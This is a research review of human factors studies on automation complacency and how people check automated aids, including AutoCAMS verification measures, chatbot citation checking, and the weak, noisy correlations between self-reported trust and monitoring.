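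The kind of failure also made a large difference. Participants overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm draws attention to itself, whereas people have to look for a fault that sets off no alarm. Someone with the same attitude to the automation could therefore appear much more complacent in an experiment on misses than in one on false alarms.

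*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) provides the most direct evidence that trust is involved. In two studies, participants performed a manual flight task while watching several simulated aircraft displays for failures. As the system's reliability increased, participants trusted it more and monitored it less effectively. At realistic levels of reliability, their monitoring was severely impaired and worsened with experience.

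These results would be expected if trust leads to complacency, but Moray's eutactic operator could produce them too. In many tasks, a more reliable system deserves more trust and needs less frequent checking, and an operator who checks less often will catch a smaller share of the failures. Greater reliability could therefore raise trust and lower detection without anyone trusting too much.

Comparing people with one another avoids part of this problem. Bailey's (2004) dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, reports two similar studies in which participants who reported more trust in automation, more confidence in it and more frequent use of it monitored worse overall. This would be strong evidence if it held among people who were all watching equally reliable systems. Even then, a poor detection score wouldn't show whether they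 had looked too rarely or had looked and failed to notice. Display difficulty had a large effect on monitoring in both studies, and people can fail to take in a complicated display however little they trust it.

### Missing advice and wrong advice

Most of these experiments involve automation that monitors for faults. A decision aid also diagnoses the fault, and it can fail by giving no advice or bad advice. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared these failures in a simulation of environmental process control. The aid worked perfectly for several trials, and people who had it diagnosed faults faster and more accurately, with a lower workload, than a control group that never had an aid. Then, without warning, one group stopped receiving advice and another received wrong advice.

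When the advice was gone, participants took longer and were somewhat less accurate. Wickens and colleagues attributed this to complacency. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell much further, which they attributed to automation bias.

The difference makes sense if people with an aid keep a less complete picture of the process. If the aid gives no diagnosis, they know they have to make one themselves, and catching up mostly just delays them. But they may not notice that a diagnosis is wrong unless they compare it with the readings. The same amount of checking beforehand could therefore lead to a slow response in one case and a serious error in the other, so the size of the error is a poor guide to how complacent the person was.

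The participants had seen the aid succeed every time, but only over several trials, so their experience justified only limited trust. An aid that is wrong one time in ten still has a 35% chance of getting ten diagnoses in a row right, so ten successes are weak evidence that an aid is excellent. Fifty successes in a row are much stronger evidence, because the same aid would have only about a 0.5% chance of producing them. A user who stops checking after the first ten may have warranted trust, meaning trust that matches the aid's actual reliability, but only by luck.

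### What a charge of complacency needs

Warranted trust and complacency can leave identical checking records. In the earlier example of the interval rule, the best interval was 6.3 hours for the more reliable machine and 3.2 hours for the less reliable one. Someone who checks both machines every 6.3 hours checks the first as often as they should but the second too rarely, which puts the second machine's total cost about 25% above its minimum.

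To call someone complacent, a researcher therefore first needs a standard of good checking for that system, given its stakes and the person's competing tasks. The standard might come from a model like Bagheri and Jamieson's, or from a task in which experts know exactly which readings a diagnosis requires. The researcher then needs a record showing that the person checked less than the standard, and by enough to matter. Detection rates are not adequate evidence of this, because they depend on luck and eyesight as well as on checking.

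The hardest part is showing that the person checked too little because they assumed the system was working. The researcher can ask people how often they think the system fails, then see whether those who give the lowest estimates have the largest shortfall in checking. The researcher can also take away the person's other tasks. If the shortfall disappears, workload was at least part of the cause, though a busy operator may also neglect the automated task first because it seems the safest to leave alone.

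The 1993 experiment doesn't meet these requirements. It had no standard for how often people should look at the automation and no direct record of how often they did. Their monitoring was poor only when they had other work. The experiment did show that busy people can become worse at catching the failures of automation that behaves consistently, which still matters for cockpit design. Complacency was one explanation of that result, but the experiment could not distinguish it from the others.

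Gemma Innes-Jones, in a 2012 conference paper that Aerossurance discusses, would prefer to replace the word "complacency" with a distinction between perceiving a risk and tolerating it. Someone may skip a check because it doesn't occur to them that anything could be wrong, or because they know something could be wrong and decide to take the chance. An accident report may well describe both as complacent, although only in the first case does the person assume the system is working.

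Occasionally there is a record of why people skipped a check. Aerossurance describes a near miss in May 2015 near Bessacarr in Doncaster, England, where a team of railway workers walked back along the track after lunch without first arranging a line blockage to keep trains away. They had walked back the same way earlier that day without incident, so they assumed there would be no problem. The whole team agreed afterwards that complacency was a factor. No automation was involved, but the case has what the experiments usually lack: an available precaution, a clear failure to take it, and the workers' own account of why they didn't.

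### Errors that nobody notices

People who rarely check automation don't learn about most of its errors, so they may overestimate its reliability. Suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and the person checks ten at random. On average, they will find one error. If they treat this as one error in 100 answers, they will underestimate the chatbot's error rate by a factor of ten. The correct estimate is one error in ten checked answers, but even a user who knows this has about a one-in-three chance of finding no errors.

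Too much trust is harder to correct than too little. Someone who distrusts a good tool but keeps using it will check its answers, find them correct and become less suspicious. But someone who trusts a bad tool won't check its answers, so they may go on trusting it for years. Each unchecked answer can even feel like another success. In the flight simulation, someone who looked away for ten seconds and missed a fault would have seen a normal gauge and a green light when they looked back.

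Automation can also become less reliable without warning. Tan and colleagues call this silent reliability degradation. Operators have to infer the change from scattered, partly random errors while they continue to work. Suppose an operator checks a very reliable machine once a day, which is the right amount, and the machine then starts to fail four times as often. If the operator keeps checking once a day, that is no longer enough, even though neither their behavior nor their opinion of the machine has changed. A researcher who looked only at the log of checks would see a steady level of trust and could not tell when it stopped being warranted.

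Users can escape this trap if they learn of errors in some other way, as when a client complains about a wrong figure. Wickens and colleagues recommend that designers make a decision aid indicate when it is less confident, which would give people a reason to check before an error has misled them. This would not help with errors the aid makes with full confidence.

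## How do experiments record checking?

To call someone complacent, a researcher has to know what the person checked and what they should have checked. Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology designed experiments that define which checks are needed and record which ones people make. The group uses AutoCAMS, the simulated life support system that Reichenbach and colleagues gave their 88 engineering students.

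AutoCAMS automatically keeps the cabin's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits. Version 2.0 can produce nine faults, such as a blocked valve or a defective sensor, each with its own symptoms. When a fault occurs, an automated aid diagnoses the cause, and the operator can check the diagnosis against readings that stay hidden until clicked.

This is an information-access experiment because the readings are hidden until the operator opens them. In the dial experiments, people could follow a pointer from the corner of their eye, and an eye tracker would have missed the check. An AutoCAMS operator who hasn't opened a reading can know its value only from memory. The method is somewhat less realistic, because operators have to click to see each reading, whereas glancing at a gauge on a real panel takes almost no effort. They may therefore look at less than they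 would on a real panel.

The researchers set the standard of good checking through a task analysis, working out which readings an operator needs to confirm the diagnosis of each fault and rule out the alternatives. A simple fault takes two readings and a harder one takes three or four. For the most complex faults, the readings alone fit two different diagnoses, so the operator needs two readings plus two interventions, which means changing something in the system to see how it responds. This applies Moray's eutactic standard to how much information an operator should open for one diagnosis, instead of how often they should look.

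### Scoring one cross-check

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, took three measures of checking from the log:

- **Automation verification time (AVT)** is the time from the alarm to the operator's first repair order, whether or not the order is correct.
- **AVIS-R** is the share of the relevant readings that the operator opened. A reading is relevant if it is useful, in principle, for cross-checking that diagnosis.
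- **AVIS-N** is the share of the necessary readings that the operator opened, meaning those that settle the diagnosis beyond doubt. Every necessary reading is also relevant. For the most complex faults, AVIS-N includes the interventions too.

AVIS stands for automation verification information sampling. Both shares count only what the operator opens between the alarm and the first repair order.

Suppose a fault has four necessary readings and two others that are relevant but not necessary. The operator opens three of the necessary readings, one of the other two, and one unrelated to the fault. The repair order goes out 25 seconds after the alarm.

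| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AVT | Alarm to repair order | 25 seconds |
| AVIS-N | 3 of 4 necessary readings | 0.75 |
| AVIS-R | 4 of 6 relevant readings | 0.67 |
| Simple click count | Everything opened | 5 |

The click count is misleading here, because a complete check takes only four clicks and this operator made more than four without finishing. AVIS-R can also be misleading. An operator who opened exactly the four necessary readings would have settled the diagnosis but would also score 0.67. Only AVIS-N distinguishes the complete check from the incomplete one.

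An operator can score 0.75 on AVIS-N and still be unable to tell a blocked valve from a leaking one, if the unopened reading is the one that distinguishes them. AVIS-N also gives no credit for a reading that the operator opened just before the alarm and still remembers. AVT is even less precise, because it includes time the operator spends reading the aid's message or switching to another task.

### Fewer clicks, same necessary checks

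In Experiment 1 of the 2012 paper, 56 engineering students worked in four groups of 14. One group had no aid and did everything by hand. The other groups each had a different version of the aid:

- an aid that only named the fault
- an aid that named the fault and listed the actions needed to deal with it
- an aid that named the fault and, once the student confirmed, carried out the whole repair.

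The students trained for one session of four and a half hours and came back on another day for the experiment, which had five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, so the aids were available only in the middle three. As in the task with 88 students, the researchers warned everyone who had an aid to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

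The aids helped participants identify faults. In the first block, the four groups identified between 81% and 87% of the faults correctly. Over the three blocks with aids, the groups that had one identified about 100%, while the group without one averaged 91%.

As the students gained experience with the aid, they opened fewer of the relevant readings but still opened about 93.5% of the necessary ones. They had apparently learned which ones they could skip. Manzey and colleagues suggest that this can be seen as the students optimizing how they sampled information. A researcher who counted every click would have seen checking decline and might have concluded that trust was growing, when the students may only have become more skilled.

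The measures also gave different results on which group checked least. Students whose aid carried out the repair took significantly less time to verify a diagnosis than students whose aid only named the fault. Overall, the groups opened a similar share of the necessary readings, but students with the most automated aid skipped more steps on the most complex faults.

At the end of the fourth block, after 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, and the three groups did not differ significantly. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to identify. Seven of the 18 who followed the aid had left something necessary unchecked, but the other 11 had opened everything they needed to see that it was wrong.

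### Looking but not seeing

According to the log, those 11 students had checked perfectly. They may have seen the contradiction and sided with the aid anyway. They may also have misunderstood the readings, but Manzey and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis. The researchers instead suggest a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, similar to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. The students may have kept opening the readings, as they had been trained to, but stopped taking in the numbers.

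The evidence for this, and against a deliberate choice to side with the aid, is the time students spent on each reading. While the aid was still right, students who would later catch its error spent about as long per reading as those who would miss it. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, the students who caught it slowed down sharply, while those who followed it kept to their usual pace.

This makes sense if noticing a contradiction takes time. Suppose the diagnosis implies a normal nitrogen flow, but the meter shows a very low one. Someone who notices the conflict will probably look again or compare it with another reading, while someone who opens the meter out of routine has no reason to pause. A student who noticed the conflict but decided to believe the aid would presumably have slowed down too.

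However, noticing the error may have caused the extra time, rather than the reverse. Time per reading did not distinguish the two groups before the aid failed, so it could not have predicted who would follow the aid when it was wrong. The average for those who followed it also covers all 18 students, including the seven whose checks were incomplete, so it does not show separately what happened to the other 11.

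Manzey and colleagues did not regard these data as conclusive either. They designed the experiment with 88 students partly to ask people directly what they had seen. This experiment appears both in the 2010 paper by Reichenbach and colleagues and as Experiment 2 in the 2012 paper. The four students who misremembered the readings they had opened fit the looking-but-not-seeing explanation.

Clicks are sometimes a better measure of checking. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), analyzed 23 engineering students who used an earlier version of AutoCAMS. About three-quarters of them followed a wrong diagnosis, and only a fifth of those had opened everything needed to check it. While the aid was still reliable, the students who later caught its error opened an average of 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who missed it.

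Clicks separated the two groups in 2008 but not in 2012. One likely reason is that the students in the later experiment were already opening nearly everything necessary. If almost everyone scores above 90%, there is little room for scores to differ. The 2008 average was 60%, which left plenty of room, though that figure refers to relevant readings and isn't strictly comparable.

### Before and after an alarm

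Bahner and colleagues took two measures of checking from the same log. The first was the number of clicks per minute in the two minutes before each fault, when the aid was reporting no problem. Someone who clicks a lot then is checking whether the aid is right. The second was the share of relevant readings that students opened after an alarm to check the diagnosis.

About half of the students had seen the aid miss two faults in training. Before an alarm, these students clicked 19 times a minute, against 14 for the others, but after an alarm the two groups did not differ in the share of relevant readings they opened. Bahner and colleagues concluded that operators can judge the parts of a system separately, so a student may doubt the alarm and still accept the diagnosis. No task analysis established how many clicks were needed, so the click rate shows which group looked more but not whether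 14 clicks a minute was enough.

Requests for raw data after an alarm are harder to interpret when the alarm may be false. The operator can act on the alarm, ignore it or check the raw data first, so an operator who doesn't check may have either believed the alarm or dismissed it.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied this choice in a simulated chemical plant. Containers passed a quality control station about six times a minute, and a red light meant that the product was bad. Participants could send the container back for rework or let it pass, while also working out orders for chemicals. The alarm system flagged 80% of the bad containers, but also 40% of the good ones. By changing how many containers were bad, the researchers could make anything from 10% to 90% of the alarms correct without changing the alarm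 system, as these illustrative numbers show:

| Bad containers | Good containers | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180 | 8 | 72 | 10% |
| 100 | 200 | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| 90 | 20 | 72 | 8 | 90% |

The researchers predicted that participants who could check alarms against raw data would do so most often when half of the alarms were correct. They expected the least checking when 10% or 90% were correct, because participants could then be fairly sure whether to believe an alarm without checking it. If so, the same low rate of checking could come from a participant who believes nearly every alarm or one who believes almost none.

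In the first experiment, participants had no way to check the alarms. Of the 35 whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. People ignored far fewer alarms in the second experiment, where they could look at the raw data.

Researchers can resolve much of the ambiguity by recording what the person does next. Among people who don't check, those who send the container for rework have complied with the alarm, and those who let it pass have dismissed it. Günzler and Manzey, in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, describe evidence that people tolerate a little uncertainty when they go along with an alarm but not when they go against it. A request for raw data may therefore show that the person is thinking of overruling the alarm, and people who intend to comply may not check at all.

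### Hovers, clicks and page views

Experiments can also record checking by chatbot users, by logging when they hover over or click on a cited source. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems but didn't mention the references to them. They treated hovering over a reference as light inspection and clicking on it as deep verification. The hover and click rates were both below 25% on every system.

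Each of these acts is only a rough measure of checking. A user can read the name of a source without moving the mouse to it, and Ouyang and Narechania acknowledge that mouse movements may not fully capture attention. A click shows that the source opened, but the user may not have read it, or may have looked at it without taking it in, like the students in the spacecraft task. None of these measures records a user who checks the answer in a textbook.

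The rates also depend on what the system offers. Only seven of the nine systems reacted to hovering, and the average number of references per answer ranged from 2.1 for DeepSeek to 10 for Claude. A user who opened one source per answer would have opened about 48% of DeepSeek's references but 10% of Claude's. No task analysis shows how many sources a proper check requires, so there is no basis for calling either percentage too low.

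The layout of a page also affects how often people hover over sources. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared four ways of displaying an AI system's sources to people writing essays. All four groups saw about 26 citations on average. People hovered over the source cards about 33 times when the cards were in a sidebar, about 26 times when they were in a footer, and significantly less often with the other two designs. Someone comparing hover counts on two commercial chatbots could easily mistake a difference in page design for a difference in trust.

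Researchers also use different units to count checking. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used records of people's ordinary browsing and found that people clicked on a cited source in 1% of their visits to pages with an AI-written summary. This rate can't be compared directly with those for the 12 students, who had instructions to judge accuracy. Many of the Google searches may have been about things that weren't worth checking.

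An experiment can make clicks better evidence of checking by including errors that people can find only by opening something. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* (2023) did this with a simulated hiring dashboard. The 93 participants in the final sample, mostly psychology students, chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. The front page showed only the ratings and a few keywords, so participants had to open an applicant's profile to discover the mistakes.

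The software logged time, clicks and pages visited. People who spent longer on the profile pages, clicked more there or visited more of them also tended to choose better applicants, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.49. This suggests the log captured something useful, though the correlations might arise because conscientious people both open more pages and choose more carefully.

The researchers also excluded four people who were unusually fast at both tasks, which is a common way to remove participants who aren't taking a study seriously. But someone who accepts every rating without checking will also be fast, so the rule may have removed some of the people the study was about.

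The total number of pages opened does not show how people divided their checks among applicants. Ten page views could mean one look at each of ten applicants or ten looks at the favorite. Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, therefore recorded how evenly people spread their searches over a set of AI-ranked applicants. More even searches were associated with more intensive searching and better selections.

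### Tests and self-reports

Running a test demands more of a person than opening a reading, because they have to make something happen and watch the result. The interventions AutoCAMS requires for its most complex faults are tests of this kind. Operators get credit in the log for performing them correctly, but researchers can't tell from the log whether the operators understood the result.

Tests are harder to identify outside controlled tasks. A programmer who runs code from a chatbot may be testing it or just using it. A program can finish without an error message and still produce incorrect output. To count the run as verification, a researcher would need to know whether the programmer compared the output with anything, such as an answer they already knew.

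Self-reports can cover checks that leave no trace, such as asking a colleague or spotting a mistake from one's own knowledge. They can also record why someone checked. But they may correspond poorly to what people did. In the hiring experiment, participants rated the quality of their decisions on four items, including whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's ratings without checking. The scale correlated only weakly with the logged measures (0.05 to 0.23).

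This is not a fair test of self-reported checking, because the other two items asked whether participants had picked the best applicants. A person can also believe that they considered everything if they never opened the pages that would have shown otherwise. Another item in *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* asked participants whether they had checked the ratings because they knew that errors might occur, so someone who had checked everything out of habit would have had to disagree.

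The questions that Reichenbach and colleagues asked after the aid's wrong diagnosis were more useful, because students had to say what the readings had shown. By comparing these answers with the log, the researchers could identify students who had opened a reading without taking it in, which neither the answers nor the log could show alone. But they asked these questions only once, at the end of the session, so the answers can't show how often this had happened earlier.

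## Do people who say they trust automation check it less?

If rare checking is a sign of trust, people who say they trust a machine more should check it less. Researchers can test this by asking people to rate their trust, recording how much they check, and calculating the correlation, *r*, between the two. It ranges from −1, where checking falls in a perfect straight line as trust rises, through 0, where there is no straight-line trend, to 1, where checking rises in a perfect straight line with trust. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in checking that a straight-line relationship with trust ratings accounts for, so even a correlation of −0.5 leaves three-quarters of that variation unexplained.

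### Six people and a simulated plant

In 1996, Muir and Moray reported two experiments in which operators supervised a simulated industrial process. Operators could leave control to the automation or do the job by hand, and they rated how much they trusted the automation. Their ratings depended mainly on how competent it seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered them, even if it didn't affect the whole system's performance. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and took over when they distrusted it. They also monitored it less the more they trusted it.

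Many researchers now assume that people who say they trust automation check it less. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn et al., 2021), a review of trust measures, includes eye tracking on that basis.

The original evidence is thin. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists a correlation of −0.41 between trust and monitoring, based on six people, and treats it as a comparison between people. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) runs from about −0.92 to 0.60. If the figure instead pools repeated ratings from the same six people, it would be better evidence, but it would show how a person's monitoring changes with their own trust, not whether more trusting people monitor less.

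Muir and Moray also found that distrust spread from one function of a component to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component. An operator might therefore watch one component closely and ignore another, and a single rating of trust in the whole plant would not show the difference.

### What the reviews counted

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence in the same people, and found that the average correlation was quite low. The paper uses "dependence" to mean using automation or following its advice, which is reliance rather than checking.

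In an earlier version of the review, in Patton's dissertation, the correlation between trust and dependence averaged 0.15 across 14 articles, so trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from six people in one of Muir and Moray's experiments.

Only four of the correlations Patton lists concern monitoring, and they come from three papers. Two are from *Keep Your Scanners Peeled* (Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues, 2016), which tracked drivers' eyes while the car drove itself and the drivers worked on another visual task. A third is from a 2012 study by Pak and colleagues, whose participants could open additional information before accepting or rejecting the automation's suggestion.

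| What researchers recorded | People | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers' gaze, with general trust in automation | 35 | −0.25 |
| The same drivers' gaze, with trust in that situation | 35 | −0.27 |
| Opening additional information | 45 | 0.35 |
| Monitoring of the simulated plant | 6 | −0.41 |

These average −0.14. Patton also gives an average of −0.31 that excludes Pak's study, because clicking to reveal information and then making sense of it, as Pak's study required, takes much more effort than a glance. On that basis, Patton suggests monitoring may be the best behavioral measure of trust.

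Glances and clicks may well relate to trust differently. AutoCAMS records people opening hidden information, which is close to what researchers count when chatbot users click on sources. The one study in the table with that kind of check found that more trusting people checked more. Patton's averages also give a study of six people the same weight as a study of 45. Weighting the studies by size, and counting the 35 drivers once, gives a correlation of about 0.05. That isn't good evidence of a positive relationship either, since it comes from 86 people doing three different tasks.

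### Three questions that sound alike

A correlation between trust and checking can answer any of three questions:

- Do people who trust a system more check it less than other people do?
- Does one person check less as their own trust grows?
- Does a more reliable system raise trust and reduce checking?

The answers can differ. Suppose three operators each look after a machine, and the manufacturer makes all three machines more reliable in April:

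| Operator | Trust in March (out of 10) | Checks per hour in March | Trust in June (out of 10) | Checks per hour in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 5 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Carla | 7 | 12 | 9 | 10 |

Each operator checks less as their trust grows, and the improvement raises average trust and lowers average checking. But in both months Carla trusts her machine more than the other operators trust theirs and also checks it more, perhaps because a fault in it would do the most damage. A researcher who surveyed the operators only in June would conclude that trust leads to more checking.

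The evidence researchers need depends on how they use the checks. To rank employees by trust, they need evidence that people who trust automation more check it less than others do. To follow one pilot's trust through a flight, they need evidence that the same person checks less as their trust rises. To judge whether a redesign has increased users' trust, they need evidence that people check a system less when they trust it more than another system.

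### Comparing people with one another

Whether people who say they trust automation check it less may depend on which kind of trust the questionnaire measures. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments that tracked where people looked while automation handled a monitoring task. The analysis separated trust in the automation's performance (how well it does the job) from trust in its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers intended). People with more performance-based trust looked at the automated task less often. The other two kinds of trust did not predict how often people looked at it.

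This makes sense if people check because they expect errors. Someone can believe that an autopilot's designers meant well and still think it drifts off course. The result needs to be tested on new data, though, because the team had apparently noticed a possible negative correlation in this data before analyzing it formally. Testing three kinds of trust also made a chance result more likely.

Merritt and colleagues found a similar pattern while developing their complacency questionnaire. They asked 475 people online to imagine being very busy and to say how often they would monitor automation such as a self-driving car or a jet's autopilot. A general tendency to trust machines only weakly predicted less monitoring (−0.15). Expecting automation to perform nearly perfectly was a somewhat better predictor (−0.25). The best predictor was a set of items about monitoring itself, such as whether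 constantly watching an automated system is a waste of time (−0.38).

Attitudes to monitoring correlated only weakly with general trust in machines (0.16), so someone may think that watching automation is a waste of time without being especially trusting. However, nobody in the study monitored anything. The questions also overlap, since a person who says that running automation rarely needs attention has nearly answered how often they would watch it.

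Recent experiments with AI systems have recorded people's actual checking behavior. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 199 people answered six factual questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen, which was right for three questions and wrong for three. A browser extension logged which pages they visited. In the statistical model, a one-standard-deviation increase in trust in chatbots was associated with about 93% lower odds of visiting an ordinary website.

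That figure makes the relationship look closer than it was, because people's habits differed so much. Of the 199 people, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none. A rough calculation from the model's estimates suggests that trust accounts for about a fifth of the variation in people's underlying tendency to visit such sites. That corresponds to a correlation of about −0.45, which is still stronger than most of the other results.

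More trusting people were also less likely to consult other AI tools but more likely to send messages to the same chatbot. *The Decision to Verify* describes this as overreliance, because people were using the chatbot to verify its own answers. A researcher who counted every follow-up question as a check would have found that more trusting people checked more.

The timing of the trust questions is another problem. People rated their trust after the task, by which time anyone who had looked things up could have found up to three errors in the chatbot's answers. Checking may therefore have lowered their trust, rather than low trust leading them to check. The questions were about chatbots in general, which may have limited this effect but wouldn't have removed it.

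*Show me the evidence* (2026) also measured trust at the end. Its 208 participants decided whether to use an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, half of which the system got wrong. Two evidence documents for each claim stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them. Trust had a correlation of 0.43 with following the AI system and −0.29 with using the evidence. (The paper also reports correlations of −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35 between trust and following the system within its three groups. These are very hard to reconcile with the overall 0.43, and they average −0.29, so they probably describe use of the evidence.)

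The −0.29 comes from what participants said they had based their decisions on, not from their clicks. Clicks might not have distinguished between participants very well anyway, since 64% opened both documents for every claim and only three never opened any.

The link between trust and eye movements depends on where people look and when. *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* (2019) compared people's trust in self-driving vehicles with their gaze near a crosswalk. While crossing, people with more trust looked less at approaching vehicles, with correlations between −0.23 and −0.34 depending on how aggressively the vehicles drove. When the same people did a task beside the crosswalk, the correlations were between −0.03 and 0. This supports Kohn and colleagues' caveat that a glance is informative only when trust is relevant to what the person is doing.

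People may also look at something because they are using it. In *Investigating Shifts in Driver Attention and Trust* (2025), drivers with more trust looked at the displays inside the vehicle more often and for longer. They could have been relying on the displays, if they trusted them to show the road correctly.

Other driving studies disagree about whether trust and monitoring are related. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) cites three that found a correlation and two that did not. *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* (Tang, Lu and You, 2026) avoided the timing problem by measuring trust before the drive, but had only 30 participants, all young men. Their trust was not reliably related to how much their gaze at the instruments changed between semi-automated and fully automated driving. However, with 30 people, a correlation has to be stronger than about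 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

Participants spent 32% of their looking time on the instruments in the semi-automated car and 7% in the fully automated one. Tang and colleagues had told them to monitor the system in the semi-automated car on a tablet next to the instruments, while in the fully automated car the information was on the windshield. The instructions and the position of the display could explain much of the difference without any change in trust.

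### Following the same person

Researchers need several trust ratings from the same person to find out whether that person checks less as their trust grows. Ebinger and colleagues asked 40 drivers in a simulator to rate their trust eight times per drive while glasses tracked their eyes. The car drove itself, and the drivers could watch YouTube on a tablet.

The first drive took place in sunshine. On the second, it rained heavily, the car sometimes swerved slightly toward the lane marking, and drivers believed half their pay depended on how the drive went. Average trust fell from 5.7 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale. Drivers spent 27% of the time looking at the video instead of the driving, down from 42%. They took over manual control 3.3 times per drive, up from 1.3.

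So the same people trusted the car less and monitored it more. Everyone did the drives in the same order, but Ebinger and colleagues argue that this should have worked against their result, because trust usually grows with experience. A bigger problem is that heavy rain and the threat of losing money give people reasons to watch the road however much they trust the car.

The averages also don't show whether the drivers who lost the most trust increased their monitoring the most. Comparing each trust rating with the same driver's gaze around that moment would help, although trust and monitoring don't always change at the same pace. After a failure on the third drive, trust kept recovering for longer than monitoring did.

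*The Decision to Verify* comes closer to following a person from one output to the next. After each question, people rated how difficult it was for the chatbot, and they were more likely to have visited an ordinary website for questions they rated harder. This rating is close to a measure of how likely they thought a single answer was to be wrong. But people gave it after answering, so anyone who had already found the chatbot wrong had good reason to call the question difficult.

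### Changing the system

When researchers make a system more reliable, trust and reliance usually rise together, though not at the same rate. Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance when reliability increased. A researcher who judged trust by how often people followed the system would therefore have underestimated how much those people's trust had changed.

Checking may also fall by less than the failure rate. Under the interval rule, a machine that fails a quarter as often should still be checked half as often. Bailey and Scerbo's results went in the expected direction, but something other than trust could cause such a change. For example, a more reliable plant may set off fewer alarms, so an operator who checks after every alarm would check less often even if their trust stayed the same.

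A heavier workload can lead people to monitor automation less without trusting it more. Patton describes a 2017 study by Zhang and Yang in which people spent less time looking at the automated task as their workload increased, while their trust stayed the same. In a 2018 study by Karpinsky and colleagues, people also looked at the automated task less under a heavier workload, but their trust fell. A researcher who had only the eye-tracking data and treated less monitoring as more trust would have reported that trust had risen.

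### How noise hides a relationship

A strong relationship can look weak if the measurements are noisy. The reliability of a measure, as distinct from the reliability of a machine, is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. An hourly count of checks has low reliability if the number someone makes in one hour poorly predicts the number they make in the next.

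A correlation is the extent to which two measures vary together, divided by the product of their spreads. Random noise increases the spreads but does nothing to make the measures vary together, so the correlation moves toward zero:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of checks)

Suppose the true correlation between trust and checking is −0.6, the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, and the record of checks has a reliability of 0.4. Measurement error would then reduce the observed correlation to −0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.4), or about −0.34. Trust would appear to account for about 12% of the variance in checking, when it actually accounts for 36%.

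A study needs roughly 65 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.34. Muir and Moray's figure came from six people, and the driving studies had 35 (Hergeth and colleagues) and 30 (Tang and colleagues). Studies of this size would often miss a real relationship. Those that did find one would tend to overestimate its strength, because only an unusually large correlation would reach significance.

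Questionnaires are often quite reliable. The trust scale in *The Decision to Verify* had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93, an estimate of reliability based on how consistently people answer related questions. Records of checks are likely to be noisier, especially if they cover only a few minutes or a single click. Averaging over a longer record reduces this noise. If one block of a task gives a reliability of 0.4, the average of four similar blocks would have a reliability of about 0.73, and the observed correlation in the example would strengthen to −0.46.

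Researchers can also use the formula in reverse. With the same two reliabilities, Patton's average of −0.31 for monitoring would imply a true correlation of about −0.55. But those reliabilities are invented for the example, and a real correction would require measuring them. The correction also changes little when the correlation is close to zero. The 0.01 that Pyae found between trust and verification among chatbot users would become only 0.02.

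The formula also can't fix a record that consistently measures the wrong thing. If some employers require staff to open every source and others don't, each worker's checking may be regular enough to be a reliable measure but still depend more on the employer's rule than on the worker's trust. The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, too. When people report both their trust and their checking, as in Merritt and colleagues' survey, a wish to appear careful could affect both answers and make the correlation look too strong.

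### From checks back to trust

A correlation that is useful for describing a group may be a poor guide to one person. If the correlation between trust and checking is −0.34 and both measures follow a bell curve, then in a randomly chosen pair of people, the one who checks less will be the more trusting one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even at −0.6, the figure is only about 70%.

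In *Modeling the Interplay between Human Trust and Monitoring*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2022) describe an online study at Arizona State University in which people supervised a robot worker. They tested whether trust and monitoring were correlated, then built models that estimate how likely a person is to monitor the robot at a given level of trust.

Inferring trust from monitoring means using such a model in reverse, which also requires knowing how common high trust is. Suppose 30% of people with high trust monitor the robot, compared with 60% of people with low trust. If 80 of 100 supervisors have high trust, 24 of them will monitor the robot, as will 12 of the 20 with low trust. Two-thirds of the supervisors who monitor the robot will therefore have high trust, even though people with low trust are twice as likely to monitor it.

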